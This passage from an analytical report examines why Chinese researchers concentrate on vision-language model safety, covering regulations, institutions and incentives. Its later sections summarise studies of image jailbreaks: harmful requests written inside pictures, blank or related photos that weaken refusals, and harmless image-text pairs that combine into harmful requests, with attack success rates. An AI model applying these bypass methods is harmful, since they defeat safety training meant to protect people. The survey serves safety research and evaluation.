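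The first of the two studies also shows that a research tradition can continue far from the institution where it began. Five of its seven authors worked in Singapore, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design or Sea AI Lab, and most of the funding they acknowledge is Singaporean. The paper still counts as Chinese-affiliated because one author was at Tsinghua and another at Renmin University in Beijing. The authors' earlier work together explains the study well, while Chinese content rules are an unlikely explanation for a paper written mainly in Singapore.

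The evidence for Beihang University in Beijing is weaker than for Tsinghua, which has a run of papers on the same technique. In 2024, Zonghao Ying of Beihang led the work on SafeBench, a set of harmful test requests for vision-language models. A year later, Ying was first author of the report on a jailbreak contest that used SafeBench. This work ties Beihang to vision-language safety and, through the contest, to the vision community.

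Not all prominent groups came from computer vision. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists Fudan University's natural-language-processing group among the key Chinese safety groups, and that group's safety papers cover text watermarks, the social norms of AI agents and the risks of models that use software tools. The Shanghai AI Laboratory makes InternVL, a family of vision-language models, but the safety work that the report features is on language models. These examples do little to weaken the vision account, since they suggest that groups tend to stay with the kind of data they know. The groups at Peking University and Tsinghua are among the exceptions, since they also studied language models.

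### Conferences and a contest

The publication venues are mixed evidence for this view. The two papers that best show the move from classifiers to chatbots both appeared at NeurIPS 2023, a general machine-learning conference. The study by Zhao and colleagues was in the main conference, and the Bard study by Dong and colleagues was in a workshop, though its preprint is labeled as computer vision.

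By 2025 the subject had a firm place at CVPR too. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a contest attached to the conference's workshop on adversarial machine learning. Teams had to turn each of 180 harmful requests into a picture with text that would make a vision-language model comply. The targets in the first phase were two Chinese models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and the Shanghai laboratory's InternVL2. The organisers added a closed model and new requests for the second phase. A language model judged the answers, and a team's score was its average attack success rate.

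Eighty-six teams registered, and the top 20 advanced to the second phase. The team with the best first-phase score, 96.95, fell to ninth in the second phase with 66.22. The eventual winner, with 93.56, had been fifteenth. An attack tuned to models that a team could inspect evidently became much less effective when the targets and requests changed.

The report on the contest lists 48 authors without separating organisers from entrants. Thirty give an address in mainland China, five in Hong Kong, five in Singapore, four in Europe and four in the United States. The largest group, eight people, is from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu. The Western authors include Dawn Song of Berkeley, Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins and Philip Torr of Oxford. Ying and colleagues describe the entrants as global but do not break down the 86 teams by country, so the author list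 may not reflect who entered the contest.

Counts of safety research can miss work published at computer-vision conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, categorizes safety papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 at three general machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The largest category is interpretability, the study of how models work internally, ahead of alignment training and adversarial robustness. The count leaves out CVPR and the other vision conferences. If Chinese image-safety work appears disproportionately at those conferences, people who follow only the general ones will underestimate it.

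### Where Chinese safety research is concentrated

If skill in computer vision shapes what Chinese safety researchers do, their work should concentrate on attacks and robustness. Toner and Acharya tested something close to this before vision-language chatbots existed. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers by citations. They found 42 candidate groups through keywords, then narrowed them to eight by reading titles and abstracts. Three of the eight were on robustness and two on interpretability. The largest robustness group, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples.

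Chinese and American output on robustness both grew fast between 2018 and 2020. China lagged much further behind the United States in interpretability, where the European Union came a close second. Toner and Acharya remark that Chinese researchers had not taken up interpretability as enthusiastically as robustness. Concordia AI's 2024 report found a similar contrast in work on large models. It called Chinese robustness research strong and interpretability research limited, partly because much of the interpretability work was on models too small for its survey.

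A newer reading of ETO's *Map of Science* points the same way, but it is only a reader's informal comment in an online discussion. The reader looked for groups of safety papers in which China's share exceeded 10%. Adversarial robustness, backdoors, explainability and safe reinforcement learning qualified. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, did not, and neither did prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. China publishes a quarter of all AI papers, so its share of a group could exceed 10% and still be smaller than its overall output predicts. The map also has the same gap in Chinese publications as ETO's other figures.

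ETO's *adversarial machine learning* page has firmer numbers, with China accounting for 27% of papers from 2019 to 2024 and the United States for 18%. Nine of the ten organisations with the most papers are Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. By contrast, Tsinghua was the only non-American institution in the top ten in an earlier edition of ETO's figures for AI safety as a whole. Six of the ten leading organisations in adversarial machine learning also have authors on the ATLAS report. Wuhan University, where most contributors to the survey by Ye and colleagues are based, ranks tenth.

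These figures give the vision account only limited support. China's 27% share of adversarial machine learning papers, divided by its 25% share of all AI papers, gives a specialisation index of 1.08, compared with 1.40 for computer vision. The American index in adversarial machine learning is higher, at 1.29. China's share of the subject is therefore close to its share of AI research as a whole. That is far above its share of AI safety research generally, but clearly below its share of computer vision. The subject also includes attacks on text, speech and cybersecurity systems, and China's share of research on image attacks alone may be higher.

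The timing also fits this view poorly. Chinese institutions already led in computer vision between 2015 and 2019, but in Toner and Acharya's data the United States still published clearly more robustness papers than China in 2020. A large vision community was evidently not enough to produce a lead in robustness. According to ETO, Chinese output in adversarial machine learning grew by 105% between 2019 and 2024, while American output fell by 9%. The two sources define the field differently, with about 6,150 papers in Toner and Acharya's three robustness groups and more than 33,000 implied by ETO's shares. Even so, ETO's growth rates suggest that the Chinese lead is partly due to Americans publishing less, perhaps because some had moved on to language models.

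### Ability and motive

The continuity of people and methods shows that Chinese groups could do this work, but not why they chose to. Researchers who knew how to fool classifiers could have kept working on them or moved to self-driving cars.

The Tsinghua group needed little motive to test new models, perhaps only curiosity, because it already had the tools. In September 2023 it tested Bard with pictures from an old contest and attack methods from research on classifiers. When GPT-4V became available in October, the group ran the same altered pictures on it and had a revised preprint dated the next day. The study does not look like a defence of Chinese products either, since Baidu's chatbot did worst by a wide margin. But even this case of academic continuity involved a company, RealAI, and researchers under pressure to publish might work just as fast.

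Low cost explains less about the 2025 contest. According to Ying and colleagues, the leading ATLAS entries relied on what the pictures showed and how the text framed them, and the winning team's account of its method focuses on designing pictures and prompts. That skill is closer to writing chatbot jailbreaks than to computing gradients, and a background in computer vision helps much less with it. The prizes, between $500 and $1,200, can't have been the main attraction either, though the top three teams also won a chance to present at the workshop.

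Outside demand can steer research within a field. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's strength in interpretability may owe something to its 2016 data-protection law, which many people read as giving users a right to an explanation of automated decisions. CSET's study of computer vision contains a Chinese parallel. Chinese researchers had a disproportionate share of the work on three fast-growing surveillance tasks: recognising the same person across different cameras, counting crowds, and detecting faked faces. CSET did not establish who wanted that research. Surveillance made up only about 6% of China's vision papers in both 2015 and 2019, compared with 5% to 8% elsewhere, so it can't account for the size of the field. But detecting faked faces is itself a defence against deceptive images, and Chinese researchers were concentrating on it before chatbots could interpret images.

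## The view that rules, products and publishing incentives explain it

Skill in computer vision allowed many Chinese groups to study image safety, but they still needed a reason to choose it. One possible reason is state demand, since China regulates AI-made images in detail. Another is that Chinese companies publish many models that read or make images, which researchers can study cheaply. A third is that academic incentives favor jailbreak papers, which are quick to produce and report a clear score.

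### What Chinese rules demand of images

China had rules for synthetic images before it had rules for chatbots. The central government issued its *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since January 2023 they have applied to online services that use AI to generate or edit text, sound, images or video. A company that offers face editing must prompt its users to inform the person shown and get that person's consent. Companies must also assess, or hire a professional body to assess, the security of face-editing tools and of tools whose pictures might affect national security or the nation's image. They must add an unobtrusive mark to outputs, and a visible label to face swaps and other material that could mislead the public.

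The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They prohibit the same content in pictures as in text, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal output must act to stop it, report to the authorities, and correct the model by means such as further training, which comes close to a legal duty to do safety training.

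The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) introduced more detailed rules in September 2025. Images and videos that could mislead people need a conspicuous label, and each file's metadata must show that AI made the content and which provider supplied it. The government encourages hidden watermarks but doesn't require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata and warn viewers about AI-made content, and nobody may supply tools for maliciously removing labels. Companies therefore have a direct use for research on detecting AI-made pictures and on watermarks that survive editing.

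The most specific demands are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard with the list of 31 risks. Its appendix on assessment methods describes several checks:

- Assessors inspect by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content.
- They put at least 1,000 questions from the 2,000-question bank to the model, and at least 90% of the outputs must contain none of the 31 risks.
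- Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so the standard also limits over-refusal.

Providers must update all three banks monthly.

The standard is formally voluntary, and the appendix is marked "for reference", but companies have good reason to follow it. Kwan Yee Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for Concordia AI, that companies must assess their own safety when they register a generative service. Those assessments largely followed *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), a document from the national standards committee TC260, which later became the basis for the standard. In a note to its translation of the standard, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given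 the intense competition between Chinese AI companies.

The standard's wording also leaves a gap for vision-language models, which read pictures and generate text. The question banks must cover the types of content that a service *generates*, so a company could apparently meet this requirement for such a model with written questions alone. The standard does call for providers to monitor inputs for adversarial attacks, but it sets no minimum number of test pictures. State demand therefore explains research on image-generation models better than it explains research on picture attacks against chatbots.

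### How far the rules serve political control

The minimum quotas in the Standardization Administration of China's standard roughly show how political a test bank has to be. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. That adds up to 1,130 questions, and the provider can allocate the remaining 870 of the 2,000.

Three of the 31 risks directly concern the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to social stability. Together they require at least 150 questions, or 7.5% of the bank. A provider that also used all 870 questions left over after meeting every risk's minimum on these three would raise their share to 51%. Safety teams anywhere would recognise many of the other risks, such as pornography, discrimination, invasion of privacy and unauthorised use of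 a person's likeness.

However, officials can interpret ordinary categories politically. China Media Project examined sample questions that a body central to drafting the standard helped write. In these questions, human-rights advocacy counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art counts as possible terrorism or extremism. On that reading, a picture of a protest artwork could fail a test for terrorist content.

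There were also simpler motives for the labelling rules, such as curbing impersonation. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos that imitated the voice of Lei Jun, founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, and drew more than 120 million views. In them he seemed to complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules, sometimes with vulgar insults. Lei raised the abuse of face-swapping and voice imitation at the 2025 session of China's legislature.

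The evidence suggests that Chinese regulators care about both censorship and safety. Ng said they focused on social stability and data security up to 2024, but that the same registration system could later require tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. A researcher who works on a problem covered by these rules may therefore have no interest in censorship.

### Official testers, police and the military

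Some of the institutions that publish attacks on models also help write the rules. The Standardization Administration of China lists about 40 organisations that drafted the standard. Two of them, Tsinghua University and RealAI, tested Bard with altered pictures. Two others, Beihang University and the internet security company Qihoo 360, have jointly published a safety evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The list also includes DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

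This overlap fits the view that the state steers research, but researchers may also influence the state if officials ask for help from people who already know the subject. Commercial interests may also explain the overlap, since security companies can profit if regulators expect more testing.

Official testing shows little sign of a focus on images. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has run AI safety tests since 2024. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, apparently ones that write code, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". From the 2026 programme, Ding highlights tests of coding models, development platforms, smartphones, agents and computing infrastructure.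 He doesn't list every test, so the programme may also include some on images.

CAICT staff also write research papers. One co-wrote a paper on jailbreaks with Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), most of whom are at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Other papers have closer links to the security services. *Red-teaming the Multimodal Reasoning* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has six authors, three of whom give an address at the People's Public Security University of China, which trains police. *TVChain* (Yu, Liang and colleagues), a paper on jailbreaks of vision-language models, has seven authors, five of whom work at the National University of Defense Technology or the Academy of Military Science.

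A researcher's affiliation does not prove their motive. A military university employs computer scientists who need publications like other academics, and a police university has ordinary reasons to study fraud and malware. If these papers served political control, the choice of harms they test should reflect that.

### Chinese models as research material

The supply of open models may matter because researchers can do more with a model once a company publishes the weights. They can compute gradients and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, without paying the developer for each request. A company may change or retire a closed chatbot before anyone repeats the work.

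Chinese developers provide many such models. Those in recent safety papers include Alibaba's Qwen-VL series, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL, Zhipu's GLM-4.5V, and DeepSeek's VL2 and Janus-Pro. Alibaba and Tencent have also published weights for video generators. One release can lead to several experiments because other groups build new versions from it. At least four of the seven open-weight models that Yu and colleagues attacked are versions of Qwen or InternVL.

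Researchers also use Chinese models as tools. Yan and colleagues used models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to help construct their tests. A laboratory can therefore run much of a study on free, downloadable models, even though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not officially offer their chatbots in mainland China. Chinese researchers still test American models despite that restriction. Yu and colleagues attacked models from OpenAI and Google, and Yan and colleagues added one from Anthropic.

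People everywhere can download Chinese models, which weakens this explanation. A good supply of these models can explain why so many image-safety papers test Qwen, but it can't by itself explain why those papers are written in China, unless Chinese groups have some advantage in using the models, such as contacts at the companies or documentation in Chinese.

### Cheap papers and clear scores

A university group can write a jailbreak paper without training a large model. Yu and colleagues tested 11 models on two existing sets of harmful requests, with 750 and 741 samples. Running one attack on every sample with every model takes about 16,400 answers, a small job by the standards of AI research. The result is an attack success rate, which readers can easily compare with the rates of earlier attacks.

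Yan and colleagues, for example, report a success rate above 94%, 29 points ahead of the best earlier method. A figure like that is easier to publish than a study that ends in doubt, but it depends on choices that are easy to overlook. They gave each attack five attempts. If one success in five was enough, and if each attempt had the same independent chance, a 43% chance per attempt would produce a rate of 94%:

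1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ ≈ 0.94

Large conferences have room for many such papers. Yu and colleagues presented their paper at AAAI-26, a general AI conference whose proceedings ran to more than 27,900 pages. Images were also a less crowded subject than text in 2023 and 2024, so newcomers had fewer earlier attacks to beat.

Some researchers in the field also criticise some of this output. Yan and colleagues argue that early image attacks merely adapted tricks that had stopped working in text, and that later ones relied on fixed combinations of words and images that newer models easily recognise. They use this criticism to introduce another attack, so their own paper is an example of the publishing incentive.

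The evidence that publication rewards are unusually strong in China is less direct. Many Chinese universities used to pay cash bonuses for papers in indexed journals, but in 2020 the education ministry told them to stop tying rewards directly to such papers. Research on image jailbreaks grew after the government had officially ended this most obvious incentive. Publications still affect hiring and promotion in China, as they do in the United States and Europe. Plain-text jailbreaks take even less work than image jailbreaks because they require no pictures, so ease alone should have drawn researchers to text.

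### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models

One study allows a closer look at how these motives combine. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) evaluated two language models, a vision-language model and an image-generation model, all made by DeepSeek. Its nine authors came mainly from Beihang University and Qihoo 360's AI security laboratory.

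For the language models, they turned the 31 risks in the standards committee's 2024 document into 3,100 test questions, in Chinese and English. They left out the results for inaccurate and unreliable advice, which only subject experts could judge. The table gives the share of answers they classed as unsafe when they asked the questions without a jailbreak.

| Risk group | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
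|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Core socialist values" | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial violations | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Violations of others' rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |

In Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 and V3 both gave the fewest unsafe answers in the group that includes subversion and separatism. DeepSeek may have trained hardest on the risks that matter most to Chinese regulators, but the same group includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which nearly every developer trains against. R1 was far less safe in English than in Chinese across all four groups, so the political risks do not stand out there. For V3, the average difference between the languages was less than four points.

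The researchers did not use the state's list for the other two models. They tested DeepSeek-VL2, the vision-language model, with 1,300 requests from two public sets, SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench. Typographic attacks, which put harmful words in the picture, succeeded about 20 percentage points more often on average than attacks that relied on what the picture showed. They succeeded 40% of the time for economic harm and 38% for fraud, while the highest rates the paper highlights for the other method were 4% to 6%.

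Those low rates are misleading because DeepSeek-VL2 often replied with repeated characters or meaningless words, which the automated judge counted as safe. Ying and colleagues therefore attribute the model's good results to its poor understanding of images rather than to successful safety training.

They tested Janus-Pro-7B, the image-generation model, with 671 descriptions from another public set, I2P, and compared it with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from the British company Stability AI. On average, 43.7% of Janus-Pro's images were unsafe, against 39.9% of Stable Diffusion's. The largest gap was for sexual content, where the rates were 74% and 47%. Janus-Pro also produced fake news pictures, including one of Donald Trump's arrest.

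This is the closest thing to a direct test of state demand. The team had the official list and had already written questions for it, but for images it used test sets that other researchers already knew. The most likely reason is convenience, since new image tests take more work and their results are harder to compare with earlier papers.

### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about the papers. The table below includes the vision account from the previous section.

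| Explanation | When work should begin | Harms tested | Models attacked | Likely outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision strength | When chatbots accept pictures | Misread pictures at first | The newest chatbots | Vision conferences |
| State demand | After new rules | Subversion, separatism and other state concerns | Services offered in China | Standards and official tests |
| Model supply | After model releases | No clear prediction | Chinese open-weight models | No clear prediction |
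| Academic reward | When a new subject offers easy results | Whatever public test sets contain | Models in earlier papers | Large conferences |

Five papers show how well these predictions hold. They are too few to represent the literature, and they were chosen to include authors from police and military institutions.

| Paper | Date | Chinese models among those tested with or for images | Political harms tested with or for images |
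|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | May 2023 | 1 of 6 | None |
| Dong and colleagues | September 2023 | 1 of 4 | None |
| Ying and colleagues, on DeepSeek | 2025 | 2 of 3 | Lobbying and interference in government decisions |
| Yu and colleagues | 2026 | At least 5 of 11 | None |
| Yan and colleagues | February 2026 | 3 of 9 | None |

The timing is evidence against the view that state demand started the work on vision-language models. The *Curated list of Large Vision-Language Model (LVLM) Safety resources*, a public collection of papers, dates the study by Zhao and colleagues to 26 May 2023, more than six weeks before the Chinese government issued its rules for generative services. A draft of the rules had been public since April, but most of the study's authors worked in Singapore. China's older rules on synthetic media cover making and editing images, not interpreting them, and Chinese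 researchers were already concentrating on faked faces before those rules existed.

Rules did not start the field, but they can shape it, and state demand explains later developments better than early ones. The questions that Ying and colleagues wrote for DeepSeek's language models come straight from an official document, and they could not have written them in that form before February 2024.

**Harm categories** are the most telling evidence. Yan and colleagues tested for adult content, fraud, hate speech, illegal activity, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. Yu and colleagues tested for cruelty to animals, self-harm, violence, and financial and privacy offences, among others. They also took requests from MM-SafetyBench, but kept only the scenarios they considered high-risk, which excluded the benchmark's political lobbying scenario. The papers with police and military authors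 thus contain nothing on subversion, separatism or the national image.

Chinese researchers can evidently publish on forbidden political subjects, since the DeepSeek evaluation gives separate results for subversion of the regime and division of the state. This weakens the objection that they might avoid publishing on such subjects even when motivated by them. A stronger objection is that companies do most compliance testing privately. If so, academic papers would be poor evidence of what the state wants, but its demands would also have influenced them less.

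The models attacked fit the supply explanation. Chinese models make up 2 of the 10 tested in the papers from 2023 and at least 10 of the 23 in the later papers. But the DeepSeek evaluation was designed to test a Chinese company's models, and researchers everywhere had more Chinese models to choose from by 2025. Only a comparison with American and European papers from the same years could show whether Chinese groups use these models unusually often.

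Funding and venues are the least helpful evidence for choosing between the explanations. The DeepSeek evaluation lists no funder, and even a Chinese state grant would prove little, because the state funds university research on every subject. The paper by Yu and colleagues appeared at a general conference, as did the two from 2023. This fits the explanation based on academic rewards slightly better than the one based on strength in computer vision, but the 2025 jailbreak contest at CVPR fits both.

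State demand and academic reward do not easily explain why China's share may be higher in image safety research than in safety research overall. Chinese rules apply to text as well as images, and text jailbreaks also make quick papers, so both explanations predict a high Chinese share of safety research in general. That share is only about half of what China's size in AI would suggest. A higher share for images therefore has to come from something specific to them, such as skill in computer vision, the rules on face editing and labels, or the supply of Chinese vision models, though Chinese companies also publish many language models.

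The explanations can all be true if each accounts for a different part of the work. Earlier vision research explains who could begin quickly in 2023. The supply of models helps explain what researchers attacked later, and academic rewards help explain why so many papers report another attack on the same test sets. State demand best explains the test questions built on the official list, and it probably also supports research on fake faces, labels and watermarks.

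The evidence doesn't separate these influences for image-generation models, where state demand should be strongest. Only one of the five papers tests such a model for harmful output. The model did worst on sexual content, which is illegal under Chinese rules, common in public test sets and a concern for companies everywhere, so researchers would study it under any of the explanations. Tests for pictures that promote separatism or damage the national image would be better evidence, because only state demand would give researchers a particular reason to study them.

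## What images reveal that text-only safety tests miss

Chinese research on image safety could widen the safety agenda only if it exposed failures that text-only tests would miss. Those who think it did argue that a language model's safety training gives false assurance once the model accepts images. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) conclude in *FigStep* that this training offers vision-language models only an "illusory safety guarantee", and that developers need safety training that covers text and images together.

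Text-only safety tests miss three kinds of failure that involve images. A model can comply with a request written inside an image even though it would refuse the same request if typed. An image on the topic of a request can make the model less likely to refuse, even when the request is typed in full. And a sentence that is harmless on its own can become harmful because of the image it refers to.

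### Words drawn in a picture

A typographic image attack presents a harmful request as words in a picture. A model trained to refuse harmful typed requests may not refuse the same request in an image. The attack requires no access to the model's weights and no adversarial perturbation.

Gong and colleagues posted their study of such attacks as a preprint in November 2023 and published a later version in 2025 at AAAI, a general AI conference. Seven of the eight authors were at Tsinghua University and one was at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Some also listed a cryptography centre, a blockchain institute and Shandong University. These affiliations suggest a background in computer security, so China's strength in computer vision does not explain this paper well.

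The researchers used GPT-4 to write 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of 10 topics. They called the set SafeBench, though it is different from the Beihang test set of the same name. They tried the attack five times on each question and counted it as successful if any attempt produced a forbidden answer. People judged about 66,000 answers over the whole study.

| Model | Typed question | Words in a picture |
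|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The two most extreme rows are weak evidence of lost safety. MiniGPT-4 with the larger Vicuna model already answered most harmful questions, so it had little safety to lose. CogVLM scored low on typed questions largely because it handled text without a picture badly, often replying that the image contained no relevant information.

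The version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 is a better test because Meta had given that language model thorough safety training. On seven of the ten topics, the attack success rate rose from 5% with typed questions to 77% with images. On the other three, it rose from 67% to 96%.

Gong and colleagues used 50 of the questions to separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the wording. When they typed all the words used in the attack, including those normally drawn in the picture, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against LLaVA and 30% against MiniGPT-4. When they divided the same words between text and picture, it succeeded 92% and 90% of the time. A test that used only typed words would therefore have missed much of the weakness.

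But just drawing the original question in a picture and asking the model to answer it succeeded 0% of the time against LLaVA and 26% against MiniGPT-4. Like text jailbreaks, the attack also depended on careful wording.

Gong and colleagues then compared the models' internal vectors for harmless and forbidden questions. In MiniGPT-4, the two groups were clearly separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were drawn as images. The model could evidently read the drawn words well enough to answer, but its representation of them no longer distinguished the questions it should refuse.

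Closed models resisted the attack better, but it still raised the success rate from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. A variant designed for these two models reached 70% and 62%.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger test set in the same month. The researchers worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, East China Normal University, the Chinese appliance maker Midea and the University of Oxford. They wrote 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios and made three pictures for each, giving 5,040 samples in all. One picture showed the subject of the question, one its key words, and one both. They tested 12 models with public weights and used GPT-4 to judge the answers, after three engineers had found its verdicts about as good as human ones.

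Their headline result for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model is a rise from 41% with typed questions to 72% with words in the picture. That average combines very different scenarios. Five of them concern politics or legal, financial and medical advice, where the judge counted a political opinion, or advice without a disclaimer, as unsafe. LLaVA failed most of those questions even without a picture. Averaging the scenarios separately gives a clearer result:

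| Scenarios | Typed question | Picture of the subject | Words in a picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 41% | 45% | 72% | 72% |
| Eight, such as fraud and physical harm | 11% | 16% | 55% | 56% |
| Five on politics or professional advice | 88% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

For the more plainly harmful requests, words in a picture multiplied the attack success rate by about five. A picture of the subject without words made much less difference. Some other models looked safe only because they misread the picture or failed to follow the question. Improving such a model's ability to read pictures without further safety training could therefore make it more dangerous.

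### Pictures that weaken a refusal

In *MM-SafetyBench*, adding a picture also changed the typed question, because the picture replaced the question's key words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), from Renmin University of China in Beijing, isolated the effect of a picture more cleanly in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*. They kept 750 harmful instructions unchanged and added either a blank picture or a photograph of the harmful subject. They also tested the underlying language models. They scored the answers with a classifier trained on human ratings of harmful answers.

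| Model | Language model alone | Typed instruction | With a blank picture | With a related photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.9% | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4V | 1.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |

Even a blank image doubled LLaVA's attack success rate, although it added no information and the typed instruction still stated the harmful request in full. This failure differs from a typographic attack, which puts the harmful words in an image to bypass the part of the model trained to refuse.

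Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training that teaches a language model to use pictures. MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 both use Llama 2, but MiniGPT-4, whose developers left the language model's weights unchanged, was safer. The two models also differ in other ways, and the gap was smaller between two versions of LLaVA-1.5, which are more similar to each other. With related photographs, attacks succeeded 68% of the time when developers had retrained all the language model's weights and 63% of the time when they had trained only a small set of added weights.

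The evidence on irrelevant pictures conflicts. Liu and colleagues paired harmful questions with random pictures and found that LLaVA-1.5 still refused nearly all of them. Attack success was about 5% for illegal activity and 2% for hate speech, close to the rates for typed questions. The researchers suggest that a related picture engages the connector, which had no safety training, while with an unrelated one the language model still determines the response. That does not explain why a blank picture had such a large effect in the Renmin study. The two groups tested the same model family but used different requests, pictures and judges, any of which could account for the difference.

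GPT-4V is an exception because a blank picture did not weaken its refusals and a related photograph weakened them only slightly. A model can therefore accept images and keep its refusals if the developer trains or filters the whole system well. Li and colleagues' much stronger attack, which combined drawn words, a generated picture and an adversarial perturbation, succeeded 90% of the time against LLaVA-1.5 and 72% against Gemini Pro Vision.

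Pictures can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with jailbreaks. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. It repeated some existing text tests with related and unrelated pictures. Even unrelated pictures made models more likely to disclose private information and to express political or cultural bias. All the authors were in mainland China, at Tsinghua, Beihang, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, RealAI and the Pazhou Laboratory in Guangzhou. Several had also worked on the much narrower Bard study within the previous year.

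### When neither part is harmful

A typographic attack still contains a harmful request, so a filter that reads the words in pictures could in principle find it. In other cases, the image and the text are each harmless on their own. The test set SIUO, short for "Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output", consists of such pairs. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds on SIUO and adds new pairs, including pictures of elderly people with text about winning trust.

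A user might upload a photograph of an elderly woman at her front door and ask, "How can I get her to trust me quickly?" The table pairs that question and one about flowers with each of two photographs.

| Typed question | Photograph of a rescue dog | Photograph of an elderly woman at her door |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I get her to trust me quickly?" | Ordinary | Possible preparation for fraud |
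| "What are the flowers behind her?" | Ordinary | Ordinary |

New dog owners often ask the question, and the photograph might come from a family album, so there is no reason for a text filter to block the first or an image filter to block the second. If the filters work separately, they can stop the worrying combination only by blocking the question or the photograph for everyone. To block only the combination, the system has to interpret the two together.

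Even then, a refusal may be the wrong answer, because the user may be a new care worker who would find it unhelpful and slightly insulting. A good reply might recommend showing identification and involving the woman's family, which would help a care worker but not a fraudster. Training a model to refuse whenever a picture makes a question look suspicious would therefore make it refuse legitimate questions too.

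Clean examples are hard to write. Shi and colleagues, all at Nanjing University, kept only 129 pairs from SIUO. They rejected pairs in which the picture was already alarming, such as someone lying on railway tracks, or the text mentioned death. They also rejected far-fetched pairs, such as a question about a petrol station that supposedly implied harm to a cat. They kept 430 pairs from *MM-SafetyBench*. After rewriting and adding pairs, they had a set of 3,801.

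Shi and colleagues rated how openly each text and each picture showed harmful intent, using three levels for each, and tested 17 models on the nine combinations. When both parts looked harmless, only about 51% of answers addressed the request, compared with 93% when the picture was openly harmful and the text looked harmless. Models often failed to work out what the user wanted, which makes them less useful to an attacker but is hardly a safeguard. Shi and colleagues suggest that attackers may do better by pairing harmless-looking text with a picture that shows something dangerous without explaining it, because the model then understands the request well enough to answer it.

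### Reasoning models and video

*SafeMLRM*, an April 2025 study described in the newsletter AI Safety in China, tested five open reasoning models, which read images and write out intermediate steps before they answer. Its authors included researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China, the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University. The reasoning models were 37.44% more likely to be jailbroken than the vision-language models they were built from, although one might expect the extra steps to help a model notice that a picture and a question are dangerous together. For some topics, such as illegal activity, the increase was as much as 25-fold.

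That comparison shows how reasoning training affected models that could already process images, not whether reasoning models are less safe with images than with text. Testing that would require giving the same model the same requests in both forms.

Shi and colleagues also concluded that reasoning makes vision-language models less safe. Their results include three models tested both with and without it:

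| Model | Harmful answers without reasoning | Harmful answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 14.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235B | 11.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.8% | 14.0% |

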